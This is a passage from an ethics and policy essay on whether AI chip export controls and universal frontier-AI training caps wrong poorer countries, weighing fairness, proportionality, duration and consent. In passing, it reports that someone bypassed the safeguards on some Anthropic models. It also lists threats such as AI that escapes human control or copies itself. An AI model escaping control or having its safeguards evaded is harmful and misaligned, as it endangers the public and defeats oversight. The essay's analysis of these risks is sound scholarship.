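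That reply is much weaker when the United States stops a Malaysian company from selling a Thai company a server with Taiwanese-made chips. Barry counts preventing others from helping as a way of enabling harm, and a sale can help a buyer even though the buyer pays. *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* describes a broader case, in which the United States used its foreign direct product rule to stop chipmakers anywhere from making AI chips for Chinese designers. American officials can point out that the chips depend on American technology, which its owners could have withheld. This gives them some claim to a say in who buys the chips, but a company that sells a tool does not normally decide who may buy the products made with it.

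Blocking a foreign seller is therefore hard to describe as merely failing to help. The strictness of the duty not to block also depends on the size of the loss. Barry and Øverland mostly discuss extreme poverty and death, which are far worse than a Thai company going without one server.

The American rule of November 2026 exempts companies with American headquarters from the licence that local companies need in Brazil, so an American cloud company may profit from customers who would have preferred a local supplier. Barry regards exploitation as usually less serious than enabling harm, since the exploiter at least offers people a way to improve their situation. Harb and Leland (2019) argue in *Exploiting disadvantage as causing harm* that exploitation is itself a kind of harm. Barry accepts that people who exploit others while keeping better offers away from them give rise to cost. In Brazil,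 however, the American government keeps the offers away and the cloud company collects the profit. A critic who accused either of doing both would have to show that they acted together and that the company's terms were unfair.

In the poorest countries, the lack of chips may have several causes, each sufficient on its own. A Congolese company may face an American refusal and also lack money and electricity. Barry imagines ten people who separately dump waste into a river and kill Sally, although the waste from any five would have been enough. None of the ten made a difference, yet Barry holds all of them responsible and thinks each owes compensation. The American refusal resembles the dumping if the company applied for a licence and BIS turned it down. If nobody applied because nobody had the money, BIS had nothing to refuse, and poverty alone explains the lack of chips.

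### Pogge's claim that unjust rules are a harm

A single refusal of access may matter less than the rules of the world economy as a whole. In *Baselines for Determining Harm*, Pogge argues that citizens of rich countries, together with the elites of most poor ones, impose a global order that foreseeably keeps billions of people in severe poverty. He argues that a different design would avoid most of that poverty, and concludes that those who impose the present one are harming the poor and so have a negative duty to reform it.

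In support, he imagines a world where people have just come into existence, with income distributed as it is today. The poor there would have a stronger claim to the extra 1% of output they need than the rich would have to keep 80% instead of 79%. He also denies that progress excuses the present rules. Slavery in the United States of 1845 would have been no more acceptable if the number of slaves had been falling and their treatment improving. By the same reasoning, a government could not defend unfair chip rules by showing that poor countries have more chips than they used to.

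By Pogge's deliberately low standard for justice, an order is unjust if it leaves human rights unfulfilled when a reasonably feasible alternative would fulfil them. Chip controls alone are probably not unjust by this standard, since it is hard to name a human right that goes unfulfilled because BIS refused a licence. Pogge also assesses harm to people rather than to countries, and warns that what enriches a poor country often impoverishes most of its inhabitants, citing Nigeria's oil revenue. A quota that cost Brazilian data-centre owners a billion dollars would be a harm in his sense only if it left poor Brazilians worse off.

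The case that chip controls wrong a country might be stronger if they are judged as part of a larger set of rules. Sahebi and Formosa (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice*, suggest applying Pogge's approach to AI regulation, because the United States, the European Union and to a lesser extent China write rules that other countries must live with. Barry objects that Pogge's idea of contributing to harm is too broad, since it does not separate doing harm from enabling it. In Barry's view, people who impose bad rules have a duty to put things right, but a less strict one than if they had injured the poor directly.

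### Worse off than what?

Any claim that a rule leaves a country worse off needs a baseline for comparison. Pogge's baseline is a just global order, and Patten argues that this leaves him with a dilemma. If a just order means fair procedures, such as even-handed tariffs, rich countries plausibly do harm by imposing unfair ones. But fair procedures would leave a great deal of poverty, because governments can neglect their own poor whatever the trade rules are. If a just order means that nobody needlessly falls below a minimum, ending the harm would end severe poverty by definition. The duty not to harm would then include a demanding duty to help, and anyone who rejects a duty to help would have no reason to accept it in this form.

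The same dilemma arises for chips. If fair rules would let every country buy the chips it can pay for, Malawi would still have very few. If fairness instead requires that every country have enough computing power, rich countries could be harming Malawi even if they don't restrict chips.

Whether a limit on chips wrongs a country or only fails to help it depends heavily on the baseline used for comparison. The unenforced quota in the AI Diffusion Rule, for example, allowed most countries about 50,000 H100s over three years. At $31,000 a chip, near the bottom of the World Bank's price range, that many H100s cost about $1.6 billion. A data centre for them would need about 70 megawatts of power.

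A middle-income country whose data-centre industry would buy $2 billion worth of chips a year, or about 64,500 H100s, would use up its three-year quota in nine months. Over the three years, it would go without about 143,500 of the roughly 193,500 chips it wanted.

A country with an economy of $20 billion would have to spend nearly 8% of a year's output on chips to fill the same quota, before paying for buildings or electricity. If it spent 0.1% of its output on chips each year, or $20 million, it would buy about 645 a year, and orders that small did not count towards the quota. In three years it would have bought about 1,900, or 4% of the quota.

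| Baseline | Middle-income country with a data-centre industry | Country with a $20 billion economy |
|---|---|---|
| What it had before the quota | No loss: it keeps its chips and may import 50,000 more | No loss, for the same reason |
| What it would have without the quota | Loses about 143,500 chips over three years | Loses nothing in those three years |
| What it would have if nobody sold it any chips | Gains 50,000 chips | Gains about 1,900 chips |
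| What it would have under fair rules | Loses if fair rules would let it buy what it can pay for | Loses only if fairness also requires help |

Barry and Wisor, in *The Ethics of International Trade*, recognise complaints that a policy leaves people worse off than they would otherwise have been, and complaints that it leaves them worse off than a fair policy would. The best way to find out what the quota itself does is to compare it with having no quota, because this comparison does not require a theory of justice. A comparison with the past would excuse a rule that stopped a country from growing further, and a comparison with no sales would excuse almost any terms a seller imposed.

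The middle-income country is clearly worse off with the quota than without it, and the poor one is not. So the countries that already have some money and electricity have the best claim that the quota harms them. The poorest countries would have to base their claim mainly on a duty to help.

### Whether an unused permission matters

A quota might harm a poor country even if the country never came close to filling it. Investors want to know whether a data centre can expand, and a permanent ceiling could put them off before the country reaches it. If purchases grew by 50% a year from 645 chips, they would reach the quota's yearly average of about 16,700 in roughly eight years. Falling prices for computing power would shorten that time, because the quota was set by processing performance, not cost. But the quota ran only to the end of 2027, so it would have restricted such a country's purchases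 only if later governments had renewed it.

Barry and Wisor give a general reason to care about future growth, which is that a trade policy that looks harmless today can close off an industry a country might have built. They draw on the philosopher Roberto Unger's distinction between what a country can now produce most efficiently and what it could learn to produce. They also value the tariff ceilings that members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) accept, because exporters can then rely on access to foreign markets. Chip buyers have no comparable assurance under a quota that a foreign government can cut at will.

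Permission to buy chips can also help a government negotiate. If a foreign cloud company asks too much, the government can threaten to import chips and run its own service. The threat isn't credible if the government can't afford the chips, but a loan from a development bank could make it credible, as long as the purchase is allowed.

Some philosophers would say that a country loses freedom as soon as another state can cut off its supply. Valentini, in *Coercion and (Global) Justice*, illustrates this idea of freedom, known as non-domination, with a slave whose kind master leaves many choices open. The slave is still unfree, because the master could take those choices away. *Silicon Borders*, a 2025 Cairo Review essay on AI and global justice, similarly says that a supplier's power lies in its ability to shut down access, and compares AI with Starlink, the satellite network on which Ukraine's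 army depends. The comparison fits a country whose hospitals already rely on a foreign AI service, but it is a stretch for one that has no plans for 50,000 chips, because a permission matters less when the country is unlikely ever to use it.

### James and fair gains from trade

*Silicon Borders* draws on three philosophers to argue that chip restrictions risk being unjust. One of them, Aaron James, argues that countries trade so that all of them gain, so trade rules must offer fair gains to every participant. Rules that are fair among rich countries, such as James's example of strict intellectual property protection, can deny poor countries those gains. Chip restrictions aimed at China also affect developing countries that are already at a disadvantage, and may put them further behind.

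James's own principles, from his book *Fairness in Practice* (2012), support this conclusion only in part. Barry (2014) explains that one of them, Collective Due Care, deals with harms that economic integration can cause, such as unemployment and lower wages. It compares people's situation with what it would be if their society did not trade at all. A country that cannot buy H100s but trades in most other things is almost certainly better off than it would be without trade, so it has no complaint under Collective Due Care. It has a better case under another principle, International Relative Gains, which deals with how the gains from trade are shared, because the restrictions reduce its gains.

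Other philosophers dispute how to measure and divide those gains. Risse and Wollner (2013), in *Critical Fairness in Practice*, doubt that James can use a world without trade as his benchmark. *Egalitarian Trade Justice* sets out reasons for giving worse-off countries a larger share of the gains to narrow the gap, which would strengthen a poor country's claim.

One can object that fairness in trade concerns the terms on which people trade and does not oblige anyone to trade. This is a good defence for a company that chooses its customers, but a poor one for a government that stops a willing seller, since Barry and Wisor note that there is ordinarily a presumption in favour of voluntary exchange. WTO members have also agreed to extend any trade advantage they give one member to all members, which is hard to reconcile with an export rule that exempts a group of allies. China has challenged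 the American controls at the WTO, according to *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*. A security risk might override the presumption, but the government would have to show that the risk is real. These arguments do not support a claim by a country that is free to buy chips but cannot afford them.

### Valentini and coercion

The Cairo Review uses Laura Valentini's argument that people who coerce others or restrict their freedom, even by inaction, wrong them. On this view, the global economic system is coercive, and at some point its coercion becomes incompatible with equal respect for persons. The American government and a few companies decide on their own who gets chips and models. If the effects are severe enough, these restrictions fail to treat everyone with equal respect.

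Valentini's own claim is more cautious. On her definition, one agent coerces another if it foreseeably and avoidably places non-trivial limits on the other's freedom, compared with what the other would have had without its intervention. Coercion in this sense needs a justification, but it may well have one. A chief executive who dismisses half the staff coerces them, but may be justified if nothing else would have saved the company. Inaction does not obviously count as coercion. Valentini distinguishes between comparing a situation with what would otherwise have happened and with what would happen in a just world. A refusal to give chips away could be coercive only by comparison with a just world.

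Stopping a sale meets Valentini's conditions if the buyer's loss is more than trivial. Her example of a trivial loss is missing the last biscuit at a tea break, and her examples of serious ones include losing access to education or health care. Denying chips to a hospital that has no other way to run its diagnostic software would cause a serious loss, while the loss from denying a company a few extra chips for targeting advertisements would be closer to trivial.

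Some philosophers accept that coercion matters but deny that it creates duties of economic equality across borders. According to Valentini, Thomas Nagel thinks such duties exist only under law backed by a monopoly of force. The world has no such law, so in Nagel's view rich countries owe foreigners only humanitarian assistance. Chip controls weaken this objection somewhat, because foreign direct product rules are commands to foreign companies, backed by penalties. But the penalties threaten the Malaysian seller rather than the Thai buyer, who suffers only the consequences.

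Even if chip controls are coercive, they would not necessarily entitle every country to an equal share of the world's chips. In *Two Pictures of the Global-justice Debate* (2014), Valentini restates her view that global justice requires more than assistance but less than full equality. She is replying to Tan, who argues in *Sufficiency, Equality and the Consequences of Global Coercion* (2014) that she has not given enough reason to stop short of equality. Valentini's definition of coercion is also so broad that it covers many ordinary economic policies. It can show that the United States must justify its restrictions to the people they affect, but not that the United States would fail to do so.

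### Beitz, interdependence and the rights of producers

*Silicon Borders* takes its third argument from the political theorist Charles Beitz. Because countries depend on one another economically, principles of justice apply to the resources that economic life requires. AI infrastructure is man-made, but it increasingly works like a critical natural resource, because access to it is becoming as important as access to energy or water. Countries that share an economy must distribute such a resource fairly, so restricting access to it may be unjust.

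Beitz has defended global justice on more than one ground. Valentini cites Beitz's 1983 work for the view that all persons are moral equals, and his 1999 work for the view that global institutions resemble those within a country. The essay relies on interdependence alone, so a very poor country that trades little would have a weaker claim although its need is greater. An appeal to moral equality avoids this problem. But it would support a claim to resources whether or not anyone restricted chips, which makes it an argument for assistance.

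One objection to comparing chips with natural resources is that a producer owes strangers no access to what it made. Nobody made oil or water, but Nvidia designed the H100 and TSMC built it. This is a serious objection to any claim that poor countries should get chips free or below the market price. It does not justify export controls, however, because a producer's right to its product includes the right to sell it. A Brazilian company with the money to buy chips is asking the American government to let Nvidia sell them.

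The objection also understates how much production depends on other countries. Sahebi and Formosa point out that low- and middle-income countries supply many of the minerals and much of the labour behind AI, often in bad conditions and for low wages. Suppliers who received too little have a claim to better pay and safer work, but this supports a claim to chips only if access to computing power is a suitable way to make up for what they lost.

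## Whether the danger of frontier AI justifies an unequal limit

A government that stops a foreign company from buying chips owes the buyer a reason. Protecting its own industry is a poor one, but preventing a catastrophe would be a good one. Supporters of limits on frontier AI could argue as follows:

1. Wide access to frontier computing power puts everyone at serious risk.
2. The limit lowers that risk.
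3. No gentler measure would lower it as much.
4. The burdens of the limit are in proportion to the risk it removes.
5. Countries share those burdens fairly.

If all five premises are true, the limit is permissible even though some countries go without frontier AI because of it. But the premises may not be true of every limit. When the United States refuses to license chips for a Congolese company, it singles out a country, while the training cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues would apply to every developer in the world.

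### Who creates the danger and who could withstand it

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, lists dangers that governments might want to reduce, including AI systems that act on their own and could cause human extinction, military AI that undermines deterrence, misuse such as engineered pandemics, and rising unemployment. Some of these are still speculative, but attacks on computer systems are not. The American order of June 2026 required a licence before Anthropic could transfer its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Reports suggest that someone had bypassed the models' safeguards, which exposed abilities such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

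Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) argued that the case for strict chip controls depends on whether superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, is close. It also claimed that progress had levelled off, but models released since then have disproved this. Even if superintelligence is far off, a model that can break into a hospital's computers is dangerous.

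A universal cap fits this danger fairly well because the largest training runs create most of it, and those runs take place almost entirely in the United States and China, both of which the cap would bind. To justify denying chips to a particular country, a government has to show that the country would add to the danger. For China, it can point to military and cyber uses. A Congolese company with sixteen H100s could not train a frontier model, and although it could run a downloaded one, so could anyone else with the hardware.

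Poor countries may also have more to fear from AI than rich ones. Many have few engineers who could restore a power grid after an attack, and weak health systems that would struggle with an engineered disease. If criminals used AI to empty accounts at a new digital bank, customers might go back to cash and the country could lose years of progress. These countries therefore have good reason to want developers in the United States and China to be careful.

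That is no reason to deny them chips, however, because attackers can work from anywhere. Denial may even leave these countries more exposed, since a model that finds software flaws can also help engineers fix them. The argument from weakness is stronger where the attackers are local, such as an armed group that wants to flood a divided country with false reports, but the group could probably do this with a rented service or a small model on a laptop.

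### What delay would cost the poor and the sick

If advanced AI would save lives, delaying it costs lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates how much risk people alive today should accept to get it sooner, leaving future generations aside. People now have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom, a philosopher, supposes that superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, a launch raises life expectancy when

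(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

This result comes mostly from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the risk would have to be below 33%. With the same 20-year gain, someone with 10 years left would break even at a risk of 67% (1 − 10/30). So would someone with 40 years left whose life would also become twice as good (1 − 40/120).

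Bostrom concludes that old, sick or poor people should prefer an earlier launch than healthy and comfortable people. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to the interests of the worst off, would therefore accept less delay. Bostrom thinks this conclusion holds for poor countries despite their younger populations, because people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

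These calculations assume that everyone gets the benefits. Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others, but leaves this outside the paper's scope. Suppose a poor person has only a one-in-four chance of getting the treatment that adds 20 years. Life expectancy after a successful launch is then 45 years instead of 60, and the break-even risk falls from 33% to 11%. If the treatment gives 1,400 years, the same odds lower the break-even risk only from 97% to 89%. So poor people have a strong reason to hurry if the treatments would reach them, or if the possible gain is enormous.

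Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, even though it breaks even on average. Allowing for this aversion to risk makes the best delay longer. Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position Haggstrom finds abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom writes that the analysis does not by itself imply any policy. In many cases it favours some delay, because safety research can lower the risk in the meantime, though the best wait is usually less than ten years. In a more detailed model, developers often do best to pause for some months or a few years once they have the system and can test it.

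A rough calculation shows how much the acceptable delay depends on the size of the danger. According to Bostrom, about 170,000 people die every day. Suppose superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths as soon as it arrived. In a world of eight billion people, a delay would save as many lives as it lost if it lowered the probability of human extinction by the following amounts.

| Delay | Deaths during the delay | Reduction in extinction risk needed to break even |
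|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 15 million | 0.2 percentage points |
| 5 years | 310 million | 3.9 percentage points |
| 10 years | 620 million | 7.8 percentage points |
| 30 years | 1.9 billion | 23 percentage points |

Superintelligence would not prevent every death at once, so the true thresholds are lower. On these figures, someone who put the total risk at 1% could not justify a delay of more than about fifteen months, even if it eliminated the risk. Scher and colleagues think extinction is probable, so they could justify a delay of decades. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 while spreading power across more companies and countries. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, that delay would have to lower the risk by up to 7.8 percentage points to be justified.

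The harm of delaying superintelligence therefore counts against a cap that lasts for decades, but hardly against a 90-day wait. It does not apply directly to denying chips to one poor country, because that would not delay superintelligence. People in that country would lose only what they could have done with the chips.

### What chip controls have achieved

American controls have helped keep China short of computing power. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, and Epoch AI found that their share had fallen over time. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. The Council on Foreign Relations sees this shortfall as evidence that the controls are working. It estimates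 that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would have supplied more computing power than China could produce itself until at least 2028.

Chinese models have nevertheless stayed close to American ones. In July 2026 Moonshot, a Chinese start-up with about 300 employees, released Kimi K3, which early assessments placed level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but below the best American models (The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*). On a general index of ability, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January, according to Epoch AI. The British government's AI Security Institute measured skill at cyberattacks. It found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, as reported in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading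 Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

The gap might have been smaller still without the controls, which until recently were also easy to avoid. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites an estimate that rented foreign computers provide nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth. The amount of smuggling is very uncertain, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's total. Trade records also suggest a lot of smuggling. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

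The November 2026 rule on rented computing power may have a larger effect. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its foreign computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Tencent's president has also said that its model training will slow down. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap could grow to nine months.

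These are forecasts, and chips are only part of the explanation. A source told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times, that Z.ai's next model was late partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The rule has also not yet had its full effect. Some data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

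Few analysts expect the controls to hold China back permanently. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* notes that Western controls during the Cold War delayed the other side's technology but did not stop it. The bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025, the Hindustan Times reports. That is compatible with Epoch AI's low forecast for Huawei, because a country can make nearly all its own chips and still have very few. The Internet Governance Project (2026), which opposes the controls, observes that the debate has moved from whether they can contain China to how long they can delay it.

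#### Whether slowing China makes the world safer

A delay lowers the risk only if people use the time to prepare. If models that can attack computer systems become freely available nine months after the first closed model of that kind, instead of four to seven, software companies get two to five more months to fix flaws. Poor countries would benefit too, if they install the fixes.

The controls may also have encouraged Chinese companies to release their models openly. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted how often programmers copied open AI projects to develop them further. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. The increase was largest around export controls. Jin and colleagues call this an association,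 and the Chinese government had been promoting open software for years before the controls. But Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, gives a plausible reason for a link. According to The Decoder, he thinks Chinese companies release models partly because they lack the computing power to serve customers themselves.

If Ball is right, the controls have encouraged open releases. These make misuse harder to prevent, because nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. They are also the best chance many poor countries have of running a strong model themselves. A stricter rule that slowed Chinese developers would reduce both the danger and the benefit.

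Denying chips to low-capability countries does much less for safety. Even if a Congolese buyer passed all sixteen H100s on to China, that would add about 0.002% to Epoch AI's central estimate of what smugglers have already delivered. Larger orders are more worrying, because smugglers could set up companies in any country that BIS did not watch.

#### Whether a universal cap would work

No one has tried a worldwide training cap, so the evidence for it is indirect. Finke points out that a limit on computing power would not stop progress, since developers could still improve their data and methods. The draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict research to prevent this, but research would be harder to police than data centres. Bostrom lists other ways a pause could fail. Governments might exempt their armed forces or continue in secret, and chips and methods could improve so much during the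 pause that AI would advance dangerously fast once it ended. A cap that everyone obeyed would probably lower the risk more than chip controls do, because it would restrain the leading developers, but it is much less certain that everyone would obey.

### Gentler measures

When a country poses little danger itself, the main reason to refuse it chips is that someone might resell them. Checking where the chips are could deal with much of that problem. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes checks that exporters and BIS could introduce quickly. Most of them rely on documents that an owner could forge, but smugglers would find it harder and more expensive to get around several checks at once. According to the Hindustan Times, Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it had deployed technology to track its chips' location.

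Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends combining several kinds of control. Governments would set thresholds for the computing power used in training, check who rents frontier systems through the cloud, and restrict what people can ask models to do and on what scale. Some of these controls could be intrusive, but they depend on what a customer does. A Congolese university could therefore pass them by behaving well, which would not exempt it from an embargo on its country.

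These measures will not work everywhere. In a war zone, an armed group could seize a server, and inspectors might be unable to visit. But BIS could still let a hospital or university there rent computers in a safer country under a standing approval, so the provider need not worry about breaking the rules. Refusing every sale by default therefore seems stricter than necessary for small buyers, though perhaps not for large ones.

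A ban on foreigners' access to a model is also hard to defend as the least restrictive measure that would work. If someone finds a way around a model's safeguards, an American criminal can use it as easily as a Kenyan one. It would make more sense to block the dangerous function for everyone until the company fixed it. A short ban on all access to the model might be justifiable while the company worked out how to do that.

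Governments could restrict AI systems by what they can do instead of imposing a universal cap on computing power. They could ban systems that can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks without human help, and leave other large models alone. Finke considers this possible in principle, but points out that nobody has defined such abilities in a way that developers could not get around. Inspectors can measure computing power more easily, so a cap gives governments a rule they can check, although it also restricts some harmless work. That restriction becomes harder to defend as tests of ability improve.

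### What people who pose no threat may have to bear

In *Economic Statecraft* (2019), the philosopher Cécile Fabre addresses the similar problem of when governments may use economic sanctions to enforce human rights. She thinks people have a presumptive right to trade across borders, so a government needs a justification for interfering. Sanctions may be justified if they are necessary, reasonably effective, and proportionate when the harm to everyone is counted.

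According to Fabre, a regime that uses its income from trade to violate human rights cannot complain when others stop trading with it, and neither can a company that supplies it with weapons. People who have no part in the violations may still have to accept some losses, because they owe help to the victims. This duty requires only moderate sacrifices, never ones so large that someone can no longer lead a flourishing life.

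In the case of AI, a Malaysian broker who diverts chips to a military laboratory contributes to the danger and has little to complain about if BIS stops the sales. The honest owner of a data centre in São Paulo contributes nothing to the danger but, if it is grave, might still have to wait for a licence and lose some profit. A Congolese clinic that could not run its diagnostic software would lose something its patients need, and a duty to make moderate sacrifices does not require such a loss.

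Fabre mainly discusses governments that are already violating rights, whereas most of the harm from frontier AI has yet to happen. Few chip buyers have done anything to lose their right to trade. When the effects of a sanction are uncertain, Fabre recommends caution, because wrongly doing harm is worse, other things being equal, than wrongly allowing it. She therefore prefers narrow sanctions against people known to contribute significantly to abuses. Her view would allow BIS to block known smugglers and military users, but it is hard to reconcile with refusing chips to a whole country by default.

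One could object that a government shares responsibility for the sales it permits. If the United States let Nvidia sell chips to a regime that used them to track down dissidents, it would have helped the regime. Both selling and refusing could then contribute to harm, so caution would not clearly favour selling. This objection applies to some governments under an arms embargo, but much less to a small sale to a hospital or university.

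Experience with sanctions is another reason for caution. A statistical study presented by HEC Paris found that sanctions meant to improve human rights often make them worse, and that most fail a legal test of proportionality. Narrowly targeted sanctions were no less harmful than others. Chip controls affect one product and cannot cause hunger as a general trade embargo can, so their harm is probably much smaller. But the study gives reason to doubt that a restriction will hurt only the people it is meant for.

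#### The part of the danger that a restriction removes

Almost any loss looks small next to human extinction, so a government that weighed a country's loss against the whole danger of AI could justify nearly any restriction. The fair comparison is between the country's loss and the part of the danger that the restriction removes. Refusing sixteen chips to a Congolese university does the world very little harm, but it also makes the world hardly any safer, and even a small loss is disproportionate if the restriction achieves nothing.

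A better reason to include countries that pose no threat in a universal cap is that a foreign company could build a data centre in an exempt country, such as Malawi, and train a model there that was illegal everywhere else. The cap therefore has to forbid very large training runs in Malawi too, even though no Malawian company is planning one. Scher and colleagues would have to justify separately any rules that make it hard for Malawi to buy chips for ordinary uses, or that require its universities to give up research that makes small models cheaper.

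### Why an equal ceiling can be unequal

A cap applies equally to every country, but countries start with different models and numbers of chips. Suppose two countries join an agreement that limits every training run to 10²⁴ FLOP. Country A has already trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and owns a million H100s. Country B has never trained a large model and owns 1,000 H100s. The last row of the table is based on the earlier assumption that one copy of a trillion-parameter model needs sixteen chips.

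| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest new training run allowed | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Largest model it may use | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP, once it has trained one |
| H100s | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Copies of a trillion-parameter model it can run | 62,500 | 62 |

Country B could train a model up to the ceiling in about a month. Country A would still have a model trained with a hundred times as many operations, a thousand times as many chips to run it on, and engineers who had learned from building it. If the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, B could match A's old model after a little over four years. If the agreement stopped research into more efficient training, B would not catch up while the cap lasted.

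Country A's companies could also sell access to their old model without fear of new competitors, because the cap would forbid anyone from training another like it. They might charge more than they could in an open market. In this respect, an equal cap could work like a patent for whoever reached the frontier first.

One can reply that A gives up more, because it might have trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP the following year, while B could not have come close. Without a cap, A's lead in training could then have grown from a hundredfold to a thousandfold. A therefore bears the larger burden in terms of what it gives up, but B still has much less than A afterwards.

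Country B might therefore reasonably prefer this cap to no cap and still object that a fairer one was possible. An agreement could require A to retire its largest model or to give B access to it on the same terms as A's own citizens. If the model is safe enough for A to keep running, there seems to be no good reason to deny B the use of it. Retiring the model would be fairer than letting only A keep it, but people in both countries would lose something useful.

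Denying chips to particular countries is harder to defend as a fair way to share burdens. The state that imposes the denial keeps training its own models, and its companies may gain customers, while the buyers it cuts off did little to create the danger. If the denial is necessary, compensation might offset some of the unfairness.

### How long a limit may last

A temporary limit is easier to justify than a permanent one because people lose less, and a country that cannot yet buy chips may lose nothing. But Bostrom warns that governments could keep extending a pause they present as brief, or that it could become a permanent ban.

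Finke has studied how an agreement could avoid this, using the example of a training cap signed by China and the members of NATO. The governments would raise the cap in steps as they met agreed conditions. Finke judges possible conditions by how accurately they show that the danger has fallen, how easily governments can verify them, how much sovereignty they leave each government, and whether earlier treaties offer a good precedent.

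| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Sovereignty preserved | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events that let one country leave | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

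A fixed date for ending the cap is simple, but the danger may be no smaller by then, and companies could spend the last months preparing to start again. Progress in safety would be a better sign that the cap can end. Governments might ask a council of experts to judge that progress, though they could disagree with the council about which dangers matter most. If the cap were to end after a period without incidents, someone who wanted to keep it could deliberately cause one.

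Earlier treaties provide little guidance on when a treaty should end. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None specifies conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how a single country may leave.

Finke recommends an initial period of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the members could not agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could leave early because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice.

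The four months are meant to protect the members' interests. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that had been far behind and has now bought enough chips to train a model at the ceiling. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the members would have time to leave the agreement and stay ahead. The members would see the newcomer catching up as an emergency, though it could be that country's first chance to have a frontier model of its own.

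Finke's four criteria also leave out what countries without AI lose under the cap. An agreement could add a fifth criterion, such as whether those countries are getting access to the models that members still use. Much also depends on what happens to the cap when members cannot agree. If it ends unless they renew it, they have to defend it every few years. If it continues until they agree to end it, any member that benefits from its lead in AI can keep the cap in force by refusing to end it, and countries outside the agreement have no vote.

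## Consent, a voice in the rules, and the nuclear precedent

A limit on frontier AI could be justified and still wrong the countries it binds if nobody consulted them. A court that convicts a guilty man without hearing him reaches the right verdict, but he still has a legitimate complaint. Similarly, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) might be right to require licences for chips sent to Malaysia, but Malaysia could still object that it had no say in the decision.

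A fair procedure also makes a fair outcome more likely. Nobody knows exactly how large a training run has to be before it is dangerous, and officials in Washington or Beijing know little about how many chips Kenyan hospitals need. Governments are also more likely to enforce rules they helped to write, which matters when a limit depends on Malaysian customs officers to apply it.

The demand for consent is also an argument against having no limit. If Scher and colleagues are right about the danger, American and Chinese developers are risking the lives of people in Malawi, who never agreed to the risk. But if every affected country had to consent to a limit, one refusal could leave all the others in danger. Countries therefore have a stronger claim to be heard and to share in the decision than to a veto. A government's consent is also an imperfect substitute for its people's consent, especially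 where the people cannot vote it out.

### What excluded countries ask for

In Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026), Shivam Kumar, a law student at the University of Allahabad, makes the usual demands that a state sorting countries into groups publish principled criteria, let the affected countries help set them, give reasons for its decisions, and offer some form of review. Kumar was writing about the country tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, but the demands apply equally to the lists BIS uses now.

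American law meets some of these demands for companies. When BIS intends to refuse a licence, it tells the applicant why, and the applicant can reply and then appeal within the Commerce Department. But nobody can use that appeal to challenge the regulations themselves, so it would not help Haiti get off the list of embargoed countries. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts most BIS decisions from the usual review by American courts. Foreign governments could comment on the Diffusion Rule, but Kumar doubts that they could have contested its basic premises that way.

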